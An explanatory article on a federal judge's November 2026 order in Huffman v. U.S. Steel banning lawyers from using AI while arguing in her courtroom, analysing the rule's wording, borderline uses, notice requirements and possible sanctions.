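# A US federal judge's ban on using AI while arguing in her courtroom

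## The hearing and the order

On November 30, 2026, Nancy Rosenstengel, a United States district judge in southern Illinois, barred lawyers from using artificial intelligence while they argue in her courtroom. The ban covers hearings and trials, and it also applies to people who represent themselves. She announced it in a written opinion in an employment case, *Huffman v. U.S. Steel Corp.* At a hearing earlier that month, the worker's lawyer had answered nearly all of her questions by typing on his phone and reading out what an AI system produced.

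District courts are the trial courts of the US federal system. A district judge handles a case from start to finish, ruling on the parties' requests, hearing argument on disputed points of law, and presiding over any trial. Rosenstengel heard this case in East St. Louis, in the Southern District of Illinois.

By then American judges had a good deal of experience with lawyers' use of AI, much of it bad and most of it involving written filings. The tools run on language models, AI systems that produce text by predicting what comes next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model with a conversational interface. Because the model predicts plausible text, it can produce a fabricated citation, a reference to a case or quotation that does not exist, in exactly the form of a real one. Raw Story's *'Almost entirely dependent'* (2026), which relays reporting by Reuters, puts the cases in which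 judges have scolded lawyers over fake AI citations in the hundreds. *US judge bars lawyers from using AI in her courtroom* (Oduah, 2026), a story from the news agency AFP, recalls that two law firms had to pay $31,100 in May 2025 over an error-filled petition, drafted with AI, that they had submitted to a federal judge in Los Angeles. Rosenstengel's complaint in *Huffman* concerned a different problem.

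### Huffman's suit and the November hearing

Darren Huffman sued his former employer, U.S. Steel, alleging that it had failed to accommodate his disability, as federal law requires, with reasonable adjustments that would let him do the job. He also alleged retaliation. EconoTimes' *Illinois Judge Bars Lawyers From Using AI While Presenting Arguments* (2026) places the alleged retaliation after he filed suit, while Raw Story describes it as retaliation over the disability itself. U.S. Steel denied wrongdoing. Huffman's lawyer was Tom Applewhite.

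The November hearing was an oral argument, at which lawyers argue a legal question and answer the judge's questions about it. Both sides have usually filed long written briefs by then, so the judge can use the hearing to ask about whatever the briefs left weak or unclear. Swaine (2017) describes a norm in appeals courts under which judges first reveal their questions at the argument and lawyers answer them impromptu. He criticized the norm because he thought it made for "better theater, or hazing". Lawyers in trial courts can expect much the same treatment.

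Wilkins (2026), in *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone*, quotes the judge's narrative of the hearing at length. The first time Applewhite turned to his phone, he asked for a moment before answering. He explained that he was "just writing notes" into his "system" that "pulls up my record ...". The record of a lawsuit is the filings, testimony and exhibits that the judge may rely on, and a lawyer who checks it before answering is doing his job. Rosenstengel understood the request that way and agreed to it, "appreciating the importance of accuracy". A few seconds later Applewhite resumed his argument, largely reading from the device in front of him.

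Then he did the same with the next question and the one after that. Some of the replies took 20 to 30 seconds to arrive. Raw Story, citing Reuters, attributes that figure to the judge, and 伊文 (2026) also gives it in *美国一律师庭审几乎全靠AI，气坏法官*, published in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*.

Rosenstengel asked him whether he was using AI, and he readily admitted that he was. She admonished him "to argue the case himself" and not to rely on arguments an AI had produced.

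Applewhite replied that he had taken great care the night before to make sure his system was accurate, according to IT之家's *美国一律师打官司照着AI回答内容辩护，气得法官修改法庭准则* (2026). He said the system did use AI to pull data out of his record, but that this was part of how he had prepared to address the judge that day. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, relays his reply from the court filing by way of the American outlet TechCrunch, so this account is a paraphrase. Raw Story, citing the order, reports that he also said he would be very limited without the AI.

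Applewhite's reply was candid but probably did not help him, since it meant, in effect, that he had no other way ready to argue the case. Despite the judge's clear warning, he kept using the system, apparently for the rest of the hearing. IT之家, citing her order, reports that Rosenstengel chose not to raise the subject again that day but later wrote that she was still concerned.

The exact day of the hearing is uncertain. AFP's story says only that it took place in November. Radar Digital's *US judge bans AI in hearings and warns chatbots* (2026) gives November 12, while 伊文 writes of early November, which fits the 12th only loosely. November 12 may well be right, but it needs a better source than a technology site that does not say where it got the date.

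### What Rosenstengel found

The order's date is not in doubt. Hürriyet Daily News' *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom* (2026) dates it to November 30, a Monday. Much of the coverage followed on December 1, including that of the *ABA Journal*, the American Bar Association's magazine. Radar Digital puts the document at 34 pages, again without attribution. If that is correct, the opinion covers the AI episode alongside a full ruling on Huffman's claims.

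Applewhite had described the AI as a quick way to search a large file. Rosenstengel's central finding was that he relied on it for much more than that. He "was not using AI merely to expedite his search through the record", she wrote; "he was almost entirely dependent on it to address the Court." She was apparently correcting what he had told her, since in IT之家's version she begins the sentence by noting that it contradicts some of his statements at the hearing.

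She also found that he had "offloaded core legal tasks to AI", according to *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) in the *ABA Journal*. She wrote that she saw no sign that he "paused to assess whether any of the AI's outputs were ..." or whether the arguments served his client. He had also kept going after she told him to stop.

These findings are not equally well supported. The last is the strongest, because she gave the instruction herself and watched what happened next. The finding of dependence is nearly as strong, because she could see him type after each question, wait, and read from the screen. But she could only infer whether he checked anything. A lawyer who knows his case may recognize a correct answer at a glance, and a judge would have trouble telling that glance from plain reading. Applewhite's assurance about the night before does not really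 address her concern. Testing a system in advance gives some reason to trust it in general, but she was concerned about the particular sentences he was speaking to her, which did not exist the night before.

Reuters, as cited by Raw Story, observed that Rosenstengel did not say Applewhite's answers were wrong. Her objection in *Huffman* would stand even if every answer had been correct, unlike the objections in the Los Angeles case and the hundreds of others about fake citations, where a judge could point to a false statement in a brief. Rosenstengel described AI as a sophisticated tool that cannot replace a lawyer's judgment, and she wrote that relying on it "is fundamentally at odds with the purpose of oral advocacy". She remarked that "ChatGPT, Claude, Harvey, Gemini, and other AI agents are not licensed attorneys" in her district or any other. Harvey is an AI product made for law firms;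 the other three are general-purpose chatbots. Applewhite's description of his own system does not identify it as any of the four.

### No sanction, a new guideline

Rosenstengel imposed no sanction (a court penalty for misconduct in a case, such as a fine) and called Applewhite capable. Her leniency is a little surprising because he had ignored a direct instruction from the bench, which often gets lawyers into trouble and gave her a ground to punish him. On the other hand, it is unsurprising because he does not seem to have broken any written rule of hers about AI in the courtroom. She wrote one afterward, and described it as putting down what the court "previously thought went without saying".

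The judge added the new rule to her practice guidelines, which are her published instructions for cases in her courtroom. They now forbid the use of AI in presenting an argument to her or during trial. Judges conventionally call themselves "the Court" in opinions, and AFP accordingly reports that her court in East St. Louis updated its guidelines, which could suggest that all the judges there acted together. Davis says more precisely that she updated her own courtroom's guidelines.

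Her order also contains a footnote addressed to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as searching and reading documents for a user. The law professor Eugene Volokh reproduced the footnote on December 2 in Reason's *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"* (2026).

### How the case ended

Huffman lost. Rosenstengel stated that the AI episode had not affected the ruling, and Raw Story reports that U.S. Steel welcomed the decision.

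The type of motion she decided is harder to establish. Raw Story writes that she "dismissed" the suit, but in ordinary use that word covers any ruling that throws a case out, while lawyers use it more narrowly. On a motion to dismiss, a judge normally assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they amount to a legal wrong. On a motion for summary judgment, she asks whether the evidence the two sides have gathered leaves any real dispute of fact for a trial to settle. If it leaves none, and the law favors the side that made the motion, she rules for that side without a trial.

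The motion was probably for summary judgment, though none of the evidence identifies it directly. The keywords attached to *Judge blasts lawyer for using AI to guide responses during hearing* (Bilyk, 2026), a report for the legal news site Legal Newsline, include "summary judgment". The talk at the hearing about searching the record also suggests this, because a motion to dismiss seldom requires a search through testimony and exhibits. The copy of the opinion that Volokh links to in Reason is document 127 on the case's docket, and a suit with that many entries is usually well past its opening stage.

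If the guess is right, her statement about the AI episode is easier to believe. A summary judgment ruling depends on evidence and briefs that both sides have already filed. A bad oral argument doesn't remove any of that material, though a good one can change how a judge reads it. Still, only Rosenstengel knows how much weight she gave to what she heard in November, so readers of the coverage have to rely on her statement.

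### Applewhite's account of his system

Applewhite told Reuters on the day of the order that he had used AI responsibly during the hearing, Davis reports. According to Raw Story's summary of the same interview, he described a system that had no internet connection and drew on ten years of his records. He said it made him a better lawyer and helped workers take on companies.

A lawyer who types a client's affairs into a public chatbot sends them to another company's computers. An offline system avoids that if it really is closed, and it also can't take answers from the open web. But the judge's objection had little to do with where the text came from, so a closed system doesn't address it.

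She may not have heard these details before she wrote the order. EconoTimes reports that Applewhite described the offline system and the decade of records when she asked him about the phone, but Raw Story and IT之家 place those details in his later interview with Reuters. According to Raw Story's account of the order, he told her in court that the AI retrieved information from his case files.

The coverage also differs on how Applewhite's AI used the ten years of records. IT之家 writes that it was trained on them, Raw Story and EconoTimes write that it "drew on" them, and 伊文 describes a closed system with access to them. Training an AI on records is different from giving it access to them, though the two may sound alike to a reader outside the field.

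Training changes the language model itself. A developer runs the records through the model and gradually adjusts its internal numbers until it gets better at predicting text of that kind. This affects how the model writes and what it tends to produce. When someone enters a question, the model generates an answer from those adjusted numbers instead of looking it up in the records. A date or name in the answer may be correct or merely plausible, and in either case the model has no source page to point to.

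A retrieval system can leave the language model unchanged and store the documents separately. When the user types a question, the software searches the documents for the passages that seem most relevant and gives them to the model with the question, and the model writes an answer from them. The system can then show which passages it used. The ABA Journal reported similar advice from the bar association's technology conference, where a speaker named Hawkins recommended paid tools that take their information from limited datasets as a way to avoid made-up answers. He gave the example of a lawyer who uploads the Texas state statutes and tells the tool to pull from those. This does reduce made-up answers, but the search can still return the wrong passage, and the model can misread the passages it receives.

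Applewhite's own words suggest retrieval. He described a system that "pulls up my record for me," and when the judge admonished him, he spoke of AI that takes data from his record. Both sound like a search over stored files. But developers can combine the two methods by training a model on a firm's old files and then letting it search the current ones, and people outside the field often say "trained on" when they mean only that the software had access to something. "My record" is also ambiguous. It could mean the record in Huffman's case, the ten years of files from Applewhite's practice, or both. Counting how many outlets used each verb doesn't help, since most were paraphrasing the same conversation between Applewhite and Reuters.

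## What the rule forbids

Under Rosenstengel's new one-sentence rule, which Wilkins quotes, attorneys and self-represented litigants (parties who argue without a lawyer) may "under no circumstances" use AI "when presenting an argument before the Court or during trial". The rule has no exception for closed or offline tools, so Applewhite could not use his system in her courtroom today, whether it searched his old files or had learned from them.

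The rule clearly covers what Applewhite did and leaves lawyers free to use AI to prepare for a hearing, but how it applies to many uses in between is unsettled. Taken literally, it bars some uses that Rosenstengel gave no reason to object to, such as live captions for a deaf lawyer. It also fails to bar at least one that she would surely want to stop, in which a colleague puts the judge's question to a chatbot and passes the answer to the lawyer who is arguing.

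The wording is known from news reports that quote her order, and the updated guidelines may contain a definition that the reports left out. *Case Management Procedures* (Rosenstengel, 2024), presumably the document she has now amended, has 20 pages of instructions for lawyers on deadlines, exhibits, juries and courtroom equipment, but no rule on AI.

### Who has to obey it

The rule applies to attorneys and self-represented litigants. This includes, at least in principle, a junior lawyer who sits silently at the table. It does not cover paralegals, represented clients, jury consultants, witnesses, interpreters or court reporters.

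The wording of Rosenstengel's rule would not prevent a judge in East St. Louis from using AI on the bench, as some judges do. Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, told a conference in March that he had recently used AI during a hearing to research a question that came up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026).

The judge could tell a paralegal to put a phone away, and lawyers are responsible for the people who work for them. But she would be relying on her general control of the courtroom, not on this rule.

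### What counts as AI

None of the reports quotes a definition of "AI". The closest is the judge's remark that ChatGPT and similar products are not licensed attorneys. The products she named all write text on request, so she evidently meant tools that can compose an argument. The Jordanian news site Ammon News (2026) reports another of her reasons, that such tools lack the "embodied human knowledge and experience" behind a lawyer's judgment. That is a serious objection to asking a chatbot what to argue, but it has little force against a spell checker, which nobody uses for judgment.

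Bilyk describes the ban as one on "generative AI", the branch of AI that produces new text, images or sound. This is a sensible guess at what the judge meant, but the rule as other outlets quote it does not include the word "generative". The omission could matter a good deal, because "AI" is a broader term. The Illinois Supreme Court's reference card on its AI policy (2024) lists spell check, predictive typing, facial recognition and computer-based legal research as examples of AI, and treats generative AI as a newer subset. Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges* likewise defines AI as any computer system that performs tasks normally requiring human intelligence, and generative AI as the part that creates new content from a prompt.

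Rosenstengel is a federal judge and doesn't have to follow either document. Still, if "AI" in her rule meant what it means on the Illinois card, a lawyer could not look up a case on Westlaw, a standard legal database, during a trial, which she surely didn't intend.

An Illinois state court has already narrowed a definition of AI that was too broad. The Illinois 19th Judicial Circuit Court's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Litigation* (April 2025) defined AI as any technology that "simulates human intelligence", including machines that generate text, recommendations, predictions or decisions. That definition covers autocorrect on a phone. About six weeks later, the court's *Standing Order RE Artificial Intelligence* (2025) excluded spell check, Grammarly's grammar checker and similar technology. Rosenstengel's rule, as reported, has neither the broad definition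 nor the exclusion.

### When the ban applies

At a hearing like the one in *Huffman*, a lawyer is fairly clearly presenting an argument both while he speaks and while the judge waits for his answer. Otherwise the rule would not cover Applewhite's silences of 20 to 30 seconds. It is less clear whether the rule covers a lawyer who is seated and working out a reply while his opponent speaks. Strictly, he isn't presenting anything, but if he asks a chatbot for the reply and then stands up and reads it, he has done what Rosenstengel objected to.

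"Before the Court" is also broader than "in the courtroom". Rosenstengel holds her scheduling and discovery conferences by telephone, and the rule appears to apply when a lawyer argues a disputed point on one of those calls, even though she could not see the lawyer's screen.

The phrase "during trial" is ambiguous. It could go with "use AI", which would bar lawyers from using AI at any point in a trial, or with "presenting an argument", which would bar them from using it only while arguing, whether at a hearing or at a trial. The second reading forbids much less, because most of a trial isn't argument. Lawyers spend much of it questioning witnesses and listening to the other side do so.

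News outlets have paraphrased the rule differently. Radar Digital describes a ban on AI during oral arguments and trials, while Bilyk describes a ban on letting it guide or inform arguments. Two others are narrower, with Davis describing lawyers using AI to "formulate real-time answers" and Hürriyet Daily News describing people using it "to craft responses". Those phrases fit Applewhite's conduct well, but they are the reporters' words, so a lawyer shouldn't rely on them.

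The more natural reading is that the rule bans all AI use during trial. If Rosenstengel had meant only argument, she could have stopped after "before the Court", since lawyers at trial argue before the court too. But she may have added "or during trial" just to cover closing arguments, which go to the jury.

If the ban does run through the whole trial, it is unclear when a trial stops for the day. According to the 2024 edition of Rosenstengel's procedures, her trials generally start at 9 a.m. and she tries to finish by 5 p.m., with a 75-minute lunch break and shorter breaks in the morning and afternoon. She may take up motions with the lawyers before the jury arrives or after it leaves. Lawyers can book a conference room near the courtroom to talk with clients and witnesses. While the jury deliberates, the lawyers may go elsewhere, but they should be able to return within about ten minutes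 of a call.

In ordinary speech, "during the trial" covers all of this, as well as the night between two trial days. But a ban that included the night would forbid much that Rosenstengel never complained about. A lawyer working at ten in the evening isn't keeping a judge waiting, and he has time to check what the software gives him. The ban probably makes most sense if it covers the hours when court is in session. Even then, it's unclear whether recesses count. A lawyer could step out for 15 minutes, ask a chatbot how to cross-examine the next witness, and come back and read out the questions, which is close to what Applewhite did.

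The phrase "under no circumstances" means that a good excuse won't help a lawyer who breaks the rule, but it leaves open which tools count as AI and when a trial is under way. A lawyer with a good reason to use certain software would do better to ask beforehand, since Rosenstengel wrote the rule for her own courtroom and can presumably make an exception.

### Preparation stays allowed

Only Radar Digital reports that lawyers may still use AI to prepare documents and that whoever submits a document is responsible for it. The outlet gives no source, but it is very probably right. A lawyer who drafts a brief three weeks before a hearing is neither presenting an argument nor in trial. According to EconoTimes, Rosenstengel also wrote that AI can assist a lawyer but cannot replace the lawyer's judgment.

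The reported wording of Rosenstengel's rule does not ban AI in written work, though she could have done so, as other judges have. Husch Blackwell's *Navigating the New Frontier*, a law firm's survey of federal courts, gives the example of Judge Christopher Boyko in northern Ohio, who prohibits using generative AI to prepare court filings.

The rule forbids consulting an AI system in real time, during a hearing or trial, but not while preparing for one. A lawyer may ask a chatbot a question on Tuesday evening, for example, but not at the hearing on Wednesday morning. The hours in between give the lawyer time to look up the page that the chatbot cited, drop an argument that turns out to be weak, and think about what the judge will ask next.

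The distinction is harder to apply in a long trial, because lawyers prepare for each day after the previous one ends. Under Rosenstengel's 2024 procedures, she gives both sides her proposed jury instructions during the trial and then holds a conference about them. These instructions state the law that jurors must follow. A lawyer who uses a chatbot that evening to help draft written objections is preparing a document, which is allowed, but is doing so during trial, which the rule may forbid. Her reasons for the rule favor allowing this, as long as the lawyer checks the draft and argues the objections himself.

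### Borderline cases

The press coverage doesn't discuss how the rule applies to situations other than Applewhite's, so the answers in the table are inferences. One column is based on the rule's wording and the other on the judge's stated reasons. She could decide any of these situations differently.

| Use of software | By the words of the rule | By the judge's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Outline written with AI the night before a hearing | Allowed | Allowed |
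| Keyword search of the record | Allowed, unless "AI" includes ordinary search | Allowed |
| Search that adds an AI summary | Forbidden | Depends on what the lawyer does with the summary |
| Live captions for a deaf lawyer | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Machine translation of a party's argument | Forbidden | Doubtful |
| Colleague queries AI and passes a note | Arguably allowed at a hearing | Forbidden |
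| AI-made transcripts during a long trial | Forbidden if the ban covers the whole trial | Allowed |
| Expert witness's software | Allowed | Mostly allowed |

The outline is the easiest case to allow. A lawyer who gets one from a chatbot the evening before a hearing has finished using AI by the time she stands up to argue. The rule probably doesn't stop her from using the outline in court, because it would then also stop lawyers from reading aloud from briefs that AI had helped to draft, and Rosenstengel has apparently left such briefs alone. If the hearing falls in the middle of a trial, using AI the evening before is doubtful for the reasons already given. A lawyer who reads out an AI-written script word for word has a weaker claim to be following the rule, since Rosenstengel wanted him to argue the case himself.

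Keyword search is nearly as clear. A program that finds every page containing a witness's name is matching letters, and it composes nothing.

AI-assisted search is a much harder case. Rosenstengel complained that Applewhite went beyond searching the record, which suggests that a faster search alone would have troubled her less. But the rule has no exception for searching. A tool that finds testimony by its meaning, even when the words differ, is AI by most definitions, so a lawyer who runs one during argument is using AI.

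A lawyer may also get an AI summary without asking for one. Google now places them above many search results, and the big legal databases have their own generative features. This causes trouble for courts that tried to separate search from AI by naming products, because a lawyer can now get the prohibited kind of text from a permitted product. Boyko's order, as Husch Blackwell describes it, permits Westlaw, LexisNexis and Google while prohibiting generative AI. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a rule of Lakewood Municipal Court in Ohio, has a similar exemption in its ban on AI in filings.

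Rosenstengel's reasons suggest a different test, based on what the lawyer does after the search. A lawyer who opens the page and answers from the testimony has used AI to find something, but one who reads the summary to the judge is doing what Applewhite did.

Captions show the rule at its broadest. Captioning software uses AI to turn speech into text, so a deaf lawyer who reads captions at a hearing is using AI while presenting an argument, and the rule allows that under no circumstances. But the captions only tell her what the judge asked. She works out the answer herself, and nothing Rosenstengel wrote about judgment or advocacy counts against it. (Whether courts owe exceptions to people with disabilities is a separate question.)

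Translation is a more doubtful case because the court hears the software's output. A self-represented litigant who speaks into his phone in Polish has decided what to argue, but the program determines the English wording, and one wrong word might turn a denial into a concession. If he used a chatbot, he could ask it either to translate his answer or to supply one, and the two would look the same to the judge.

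The wording is too narrow to cover the colleague's note. At a hearing, the colleague types the question and the lawyer presents the argument, so neither does both. If the colleague is a paralegal, the rule doesn't apply to her at all. Rosenstengel would be unlikely to accept this defense, since the lawyer has handed over the same work that Applewhite did, only through another person. She could reasonably hold that a lawyer uses AI when he reads out an answer he knows came from it, whoever typed the question. The defense is even weaker at trial if the colleague is a lawyer, because the ban may then cover every attorney at the table.

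Transcripts matter mostly in trials that last for weeks, when lawyers want the day's testimony in writing by evening. Using AI to produce them would break a ban that covers the whole trial. Rosenstengel's reasons wouldn't apply, because a lawyer with a transcript still has to make the argument. But a court might object to the recording itself. Lakewood Municipal Court has a clause, separate from its ban on AI in filings, that forbids anyone in the courtroom to use AI to record, listen to or transcribe what happens there. Read literally, that clause would also forbid the deaf lawyer's captions.

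The rule covers only attorneys and self-represented litigants, so it does not apply to expert witnesses. A radiologist may testify about a scan that software helped to analyze, and the other side can question the method. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* concerns an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who used ChatGPT to help create his report. As the headline indicates, using AI this way can hurt an expert at trial even without a rule like Rosenstengel's. She would probably react to an expert who consulted a chatbot on the witness stand as she did to Applewhite, but she would need some other ground for stopping the expert.

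The lawyer who presents the expert is at greater risk of breaking the rule. Each counsel table in Rosenstengel's courtroom has connections for showing a laptop or phone on the courtroom screens. A lawyer who runs the expert's AI model live this way is using AI during trial, but showing results that the expert saved beforehand probably doesn't count.

### What a clearer text could look like

A few more words would remove most of these doubts. For example, the rule could read, "While a hearing or trial is in session, no one may use generative AI to compose or suggest what a lawyer or self-represented litigant will say to the judge, the jury or a witness."

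The words "no one" would cover a colleague who passes an AI-generated note to the person arguing, whether or not the colleague is a lawyer. Captions, transcripts and keyword searches would be allowed, since they don't compose or suggest what anyone says. The words "in session" would allow AI use in the evenings, though the judge would still have to decide about recesses. The rule would need a separate sentence on translation, perhaps requiring the judge's permission in advance. An expert witness could still use AI software, because the rule covers only what lawyers and self-represented litigants say.

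This version would be harder to enforce, because the judge would have to find out what a lawyer had asked the AI and what he did with the answer. Under a flat ban, she needs to know only whether he is using AI. That advantage is limited, because Rosenstengel did not ban phones or laptops, and from the bench she can see only that a lawyer is looking at one. At first, even she took Applewhite's typing for an ordinary check of the record.

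## Where the rule gets its force and how it differs from other court rules on AI

Rosenstengel could adopt the courtroom ban without a vote of her colleagues or a public comment period because federal judges have wide power to manage the cases assigned to them. A rule made this way binds only the lawyers and self-represented litigants who appear before her, and she can't punish them for breaking it unless they had notice of it in their own case. The ban is unusual because most American court rules on AI concern written filings.

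### National rules, local rules and one judge's guidelines

Three layers of rules govern a civil case in a federal trial court. The first, the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, applies in every district in the country and changes slowly. Barker (2024), a federal district judge in Texas, explains that an advisory committee proposes a change, publishes it for six months of comment and holds hearings. The change then needs approval from three bodies: a second committee, the Judicial Conference (the federal courts' policymaking body) and the Supreme Court. Congress can still veto it after that.

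Local rules apply throughout one district. Its judges adopt them by majority vote after public notice and comment, and the rules may not conflict with federal statutes or the national rules. A council of judges for the wider region can strike them down.

Individual judges then add instructions for their own cases. Barker checked the court websites of all 603 district judges in active service in February 2023 and found that 434 (72%) had at least one standing instruction. Of those, 176 told lawyers how to behave in the courtroom, such as where to stand or how to question a witness. Rosenstengel's ban is an ordinary rule of this kind applied to a new subject, the use of AI.

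Barker classified judges' instructions by their wording and ignored their titles, so he counted a sentence as an order if it commanded something, even in a document of preferences. His example is a court's "Judicial Preferences" page, which tells lawyers that "under no circumstances" should they email filings to the judge's office without consent. Rosenstengel used the same phrase about AI, so by Barker's test she issued an order, even though the word "guidelines" may sound optional.

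Rosenstengel can impose the ban only in her own cases. The cover page of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Illinois' *Local Rules* (2023) lists five district judges, three of them in East St. Louis. A lawyer who can't use AI before Rosenstengel could still consult a chatbot while arguing before one of the others, unless that judge also objected. Extending the ban to the whole district would require a local rule, with a majority vote and public comment.

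Under Rosenstengel's 2024 procedures, the Federal Rules override her preferences where the two conflict. This is unlikely to affect the ban, because no national rule gives lawyers a right to consult software while they argue.

### Notice under Rule 83(b)

The main legal basis for an individual judge's instructions is Rule 83(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which says a judge "may regulate practice in any manner consistent with federal law", the national rules and the district's local rules. But if a requirement appears in none of those sources, a judge may not impose a "sanction or other disadvantage" on someone for breaking it unless that person received actual notice of it in that particular case. Criminal Rule 57 contains the same protection.

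The rule's drafters added the protection in 1995. They explained in their official notes, printed just before Rule 84 in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that courts had accumulated so many internal directives that lawyers might not know about them or might struggle to get copies, and could then be sanctioned unfairly. According to the notes, a judge can give notice by handing the parties a copy of her practices, attaching instructions to the notice that sets a conference or trial, or issuing an order in the case that adopts her standing order and includes directions for getting it.

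Barker concludes that posting the rule online isn't enough. Until a judge gives notice in a case, she can't even deny a motion because someone ignored an instruction on her web page. News coverage presumably doesn't count as notice either. Under the text of Rule 83(b), a lawyer who had read every article about *Huffman* could still correctly say that nobody had notified him of the ban in the case he was arguing.

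Rosenstengel can solve this by adding a sentence about the ban to each notice of hearing. Her court already sends these notices and its orders to lawyers electronically. She could also state the ban aloud before argument begins, which would be safest with a self-represented litigant who may not have read the attachments.

Applewhite's case is harder because the written rule did not exist when he argued. His conduct before the judge's warning is a separate question from his conduct after it.

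Before the warning, he had not broken any requirement about AI that anyone had given him. Rosenstengel had thought the ban went without saying, but a judge who leaves a requirement unstated clearly has not given actual notice of it. She could have overcome the lack of notice only by showing that he had breached an existing duty under federal law or the local rules, such as a rule of professional conduct that the district had adopted.

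After the warning, Rule 83(b) would probably not have protected Applewhite. In Barker's view, a judge issues an order simply by giving a spoken or written command that she means to be binding. Rosenstengel gave Applewhite clear actual notice by speaking to him directly, in his own case, about what he was doing.

Her exact words could still have mattered. In the passage Wilkins quotes, she told Applewhite not to rely on "arguments generated by AI". He might have said he thought this banned only AI-written arguments and that he could keep searching his record. She also let him continue without raising the matter again that day, which he could have taken as reluctant permission. Neither defense is very convincing, given how much he was reading aloud. But a judge has a stronger case for punishing disobedience if her order was unmistakable, and the new guideline is clearer than what she told him.

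### What could happen to the next lawyer

The reported wording of the ban includes no penalty, so Rosenstengel would have to rely on powers that any federal judge has to punish a violation. Some judges do include penalties in their AI rules. Michael Newman, a federal judge in southern Ohio, bans AI in filings and warns that the court may strike violators' papers, make them pay money, hold them in contempt or dismiss the lawsuit, according to *From Judge Michael J. Newman (S.D. Ohio) on Use of AI*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog hosted by Reason.

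The judge's simplest response is to tell the lawyer to put the phone away. If he refuses, she can end the argument and decide the motion on the written briefs. Under her 2024 procedures, she doesn't hold a hearing on every major motion, so she was free not to offer him oral argument at all.

To impose a real penalty, the judge could use her inherent power to protect court proceedings, which applies even when no statute or rule covers the misconduct. In *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld an order of nearly $1 million in legal fees against a man who had litigated in bad faith. Bad faith is the usual test for shifting fees. A lawyer who hides an earpiece after receiving notice of the ban would probably meet it, but one who forgot that his search tool writes AI summaries would not. Any award would also usually be small. The Supreme Court held in *Goodyear Tire v. Haeger* (2017)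 that a compensatory award may cover only the legal fees the misconduct caused, which for a spoiled hearing is perhaps a day of the opposing lawyer's time.

Contempt is harsher. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 401, allows courts to fine or jail people for misbehavior in the judge's presence that obstructs justice, and for disobeying a lawful order or command. If the judge sees the contempt herself, she can sometimes punish it on the spot. But a finding of contempt generally requires a clear order and a deliberate violation, and the ban's scope is unclear in places. A lawyer could say he didn't think a transcript program was "AI" or that a recess was "during trial". Someone who kept reading from a chatbot after a direct order to stop would have no such excuse.

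Another statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1927, lets a court make a lawyer who "multiplies the proceedings in any case unreasonably and vexatiously" personally pay the extra costs. It is a poor match for *Huffman*, because pauses of 20 to 30 seconds make a hearing longer and more irritating but don't multiply the proceedings. The statute would fit better if the judge had to schedule a second hearing because the first was useless. It also covers only people admitted to conduct cases in court, so it is doubtful that a judge could use it against self-represented litigants.

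Rosenstengel could give the ban a firmer legal basis by writing it into the scheduling order she issues in each civil case. Civil Rule 16(f) allows a judge to sanction a party or lawyer who disobeys a scheduling or other pretrial order, even if they didn't act in bad faith. The order would appear on the case's docket, which would also give the parties notice of the ban.

She could also refer a lawyer to the authorities that license him, an option that doesn't apply to self-represented litigants because they have no license. In Illinois, the Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission can investigate a lawyer and seek a suspension. *An Illinois Court Responds to Hallucinated Cases*, an article from the Illinois law firm HeplerBroom, reports that the commission published a guide to AI for lawyers in October 2025, with checklists and sample office policies. Because the commission helps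 lawyers adopt AI, it is unlikely to treat AI use alone as misconduct. It would probably ask whether the lawyer disobeyed a judge or failed his client.

### Why Rule 11 is a poor fit

When lawyers file fabricated citations, judges usually turn to Civil Rule 11, which requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every paper filed with the court. By presenting the paper, the signer certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry, that his legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that his factual claims have or will likely have evidence behind them. If a brief cites a case that doesn't exist, the judge can point to the signature and ask what inquiry the signer made.

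Spoken answers aren't signed, and the drafters of Rule 11 deliberately excluded them. Their 1993 note explains that the rule doesn't cover matters that first arise during oral presentations, when lawyers may say things they would not have said with more time to think. This reasoning fits a lawyer improvising under questioning better than one reading finished sentences off a screen, but the exclusion covers both.

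Rule 11 overlaps somewhat with Rosenstengel's ban because it also covers a lawyer who "later advocat[es]" a paper he has filed, so a lawyer who defends in court a fake case from his own brief can still violate it. That provision would not have covered Applewhite's AI-written replies, which responded to new questions. More importantly, Rule 11 is about whether a claim has support, so a well-supported answer from a chatbot would satisfy it but break Rosenstengel's rule. She didn't find that Applewhite's answers were wrong.

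### Earpieces and smart glasses

Rosenstengel noticed Applewhite's system because he typed on a phone in front of her. A lawyer with an earpiece or smart glasses could receive an answer without looking down, and wouldn't need to type if the software listened to the judge's question.

A London trial in January 2026 shows how this can go wrong for the user. Gizmodo's *Judge Says Witness Wore Smart Glasses to Sneakily Inform Their Testimony* reports that Laimonas Jakštys, a Lithuanian businessman, was asking the court to restore him as owner and director of a property company. He wore smart glasses while the other side cross-examined him. The court didn't notice at first because such glasses look ordinary at a glance, as heise online's *Smart glasses in the courtroom* explains.

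The judge, Raquel Agnello, found that a person on Jakštys's phone had been talking to him. She had the glasses and the phone handed to his solicitor, according to her judgment as quoted in Clyde & Co's *The risks posed by smart gadgets to the integrity of oral evidence* (2026). Jakštys blamed ChatGPT. But 404 Media's *Witness Caught Using Smartglasses in Court Blames It All on ChatGPT* reports that the phone's log showed repeated calls with a contact named "abra kadabra", many of them while he was on the witness stand. He told the judge that the contact was a taxi driver. She rejected all of his evidence, ruled for the defendants and ordered him to pay most of their costs.

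Jakštys was a witness, and a witness has to give his own evidence, so the coaching was wrong whether a person or a machine did it. A lawyer, though, may accept a whispered suggestion from a colleague, so the case is more useful as a guide to detection. AI use would probably be harder to detect. The call log was strong evidence because a person was on the other end, but an AI system running on the phone itself would make no calls. It might keep a history of questions and answers, but a judge would hesitate to search a lawyer's phone because it holds confidential messages from clients.

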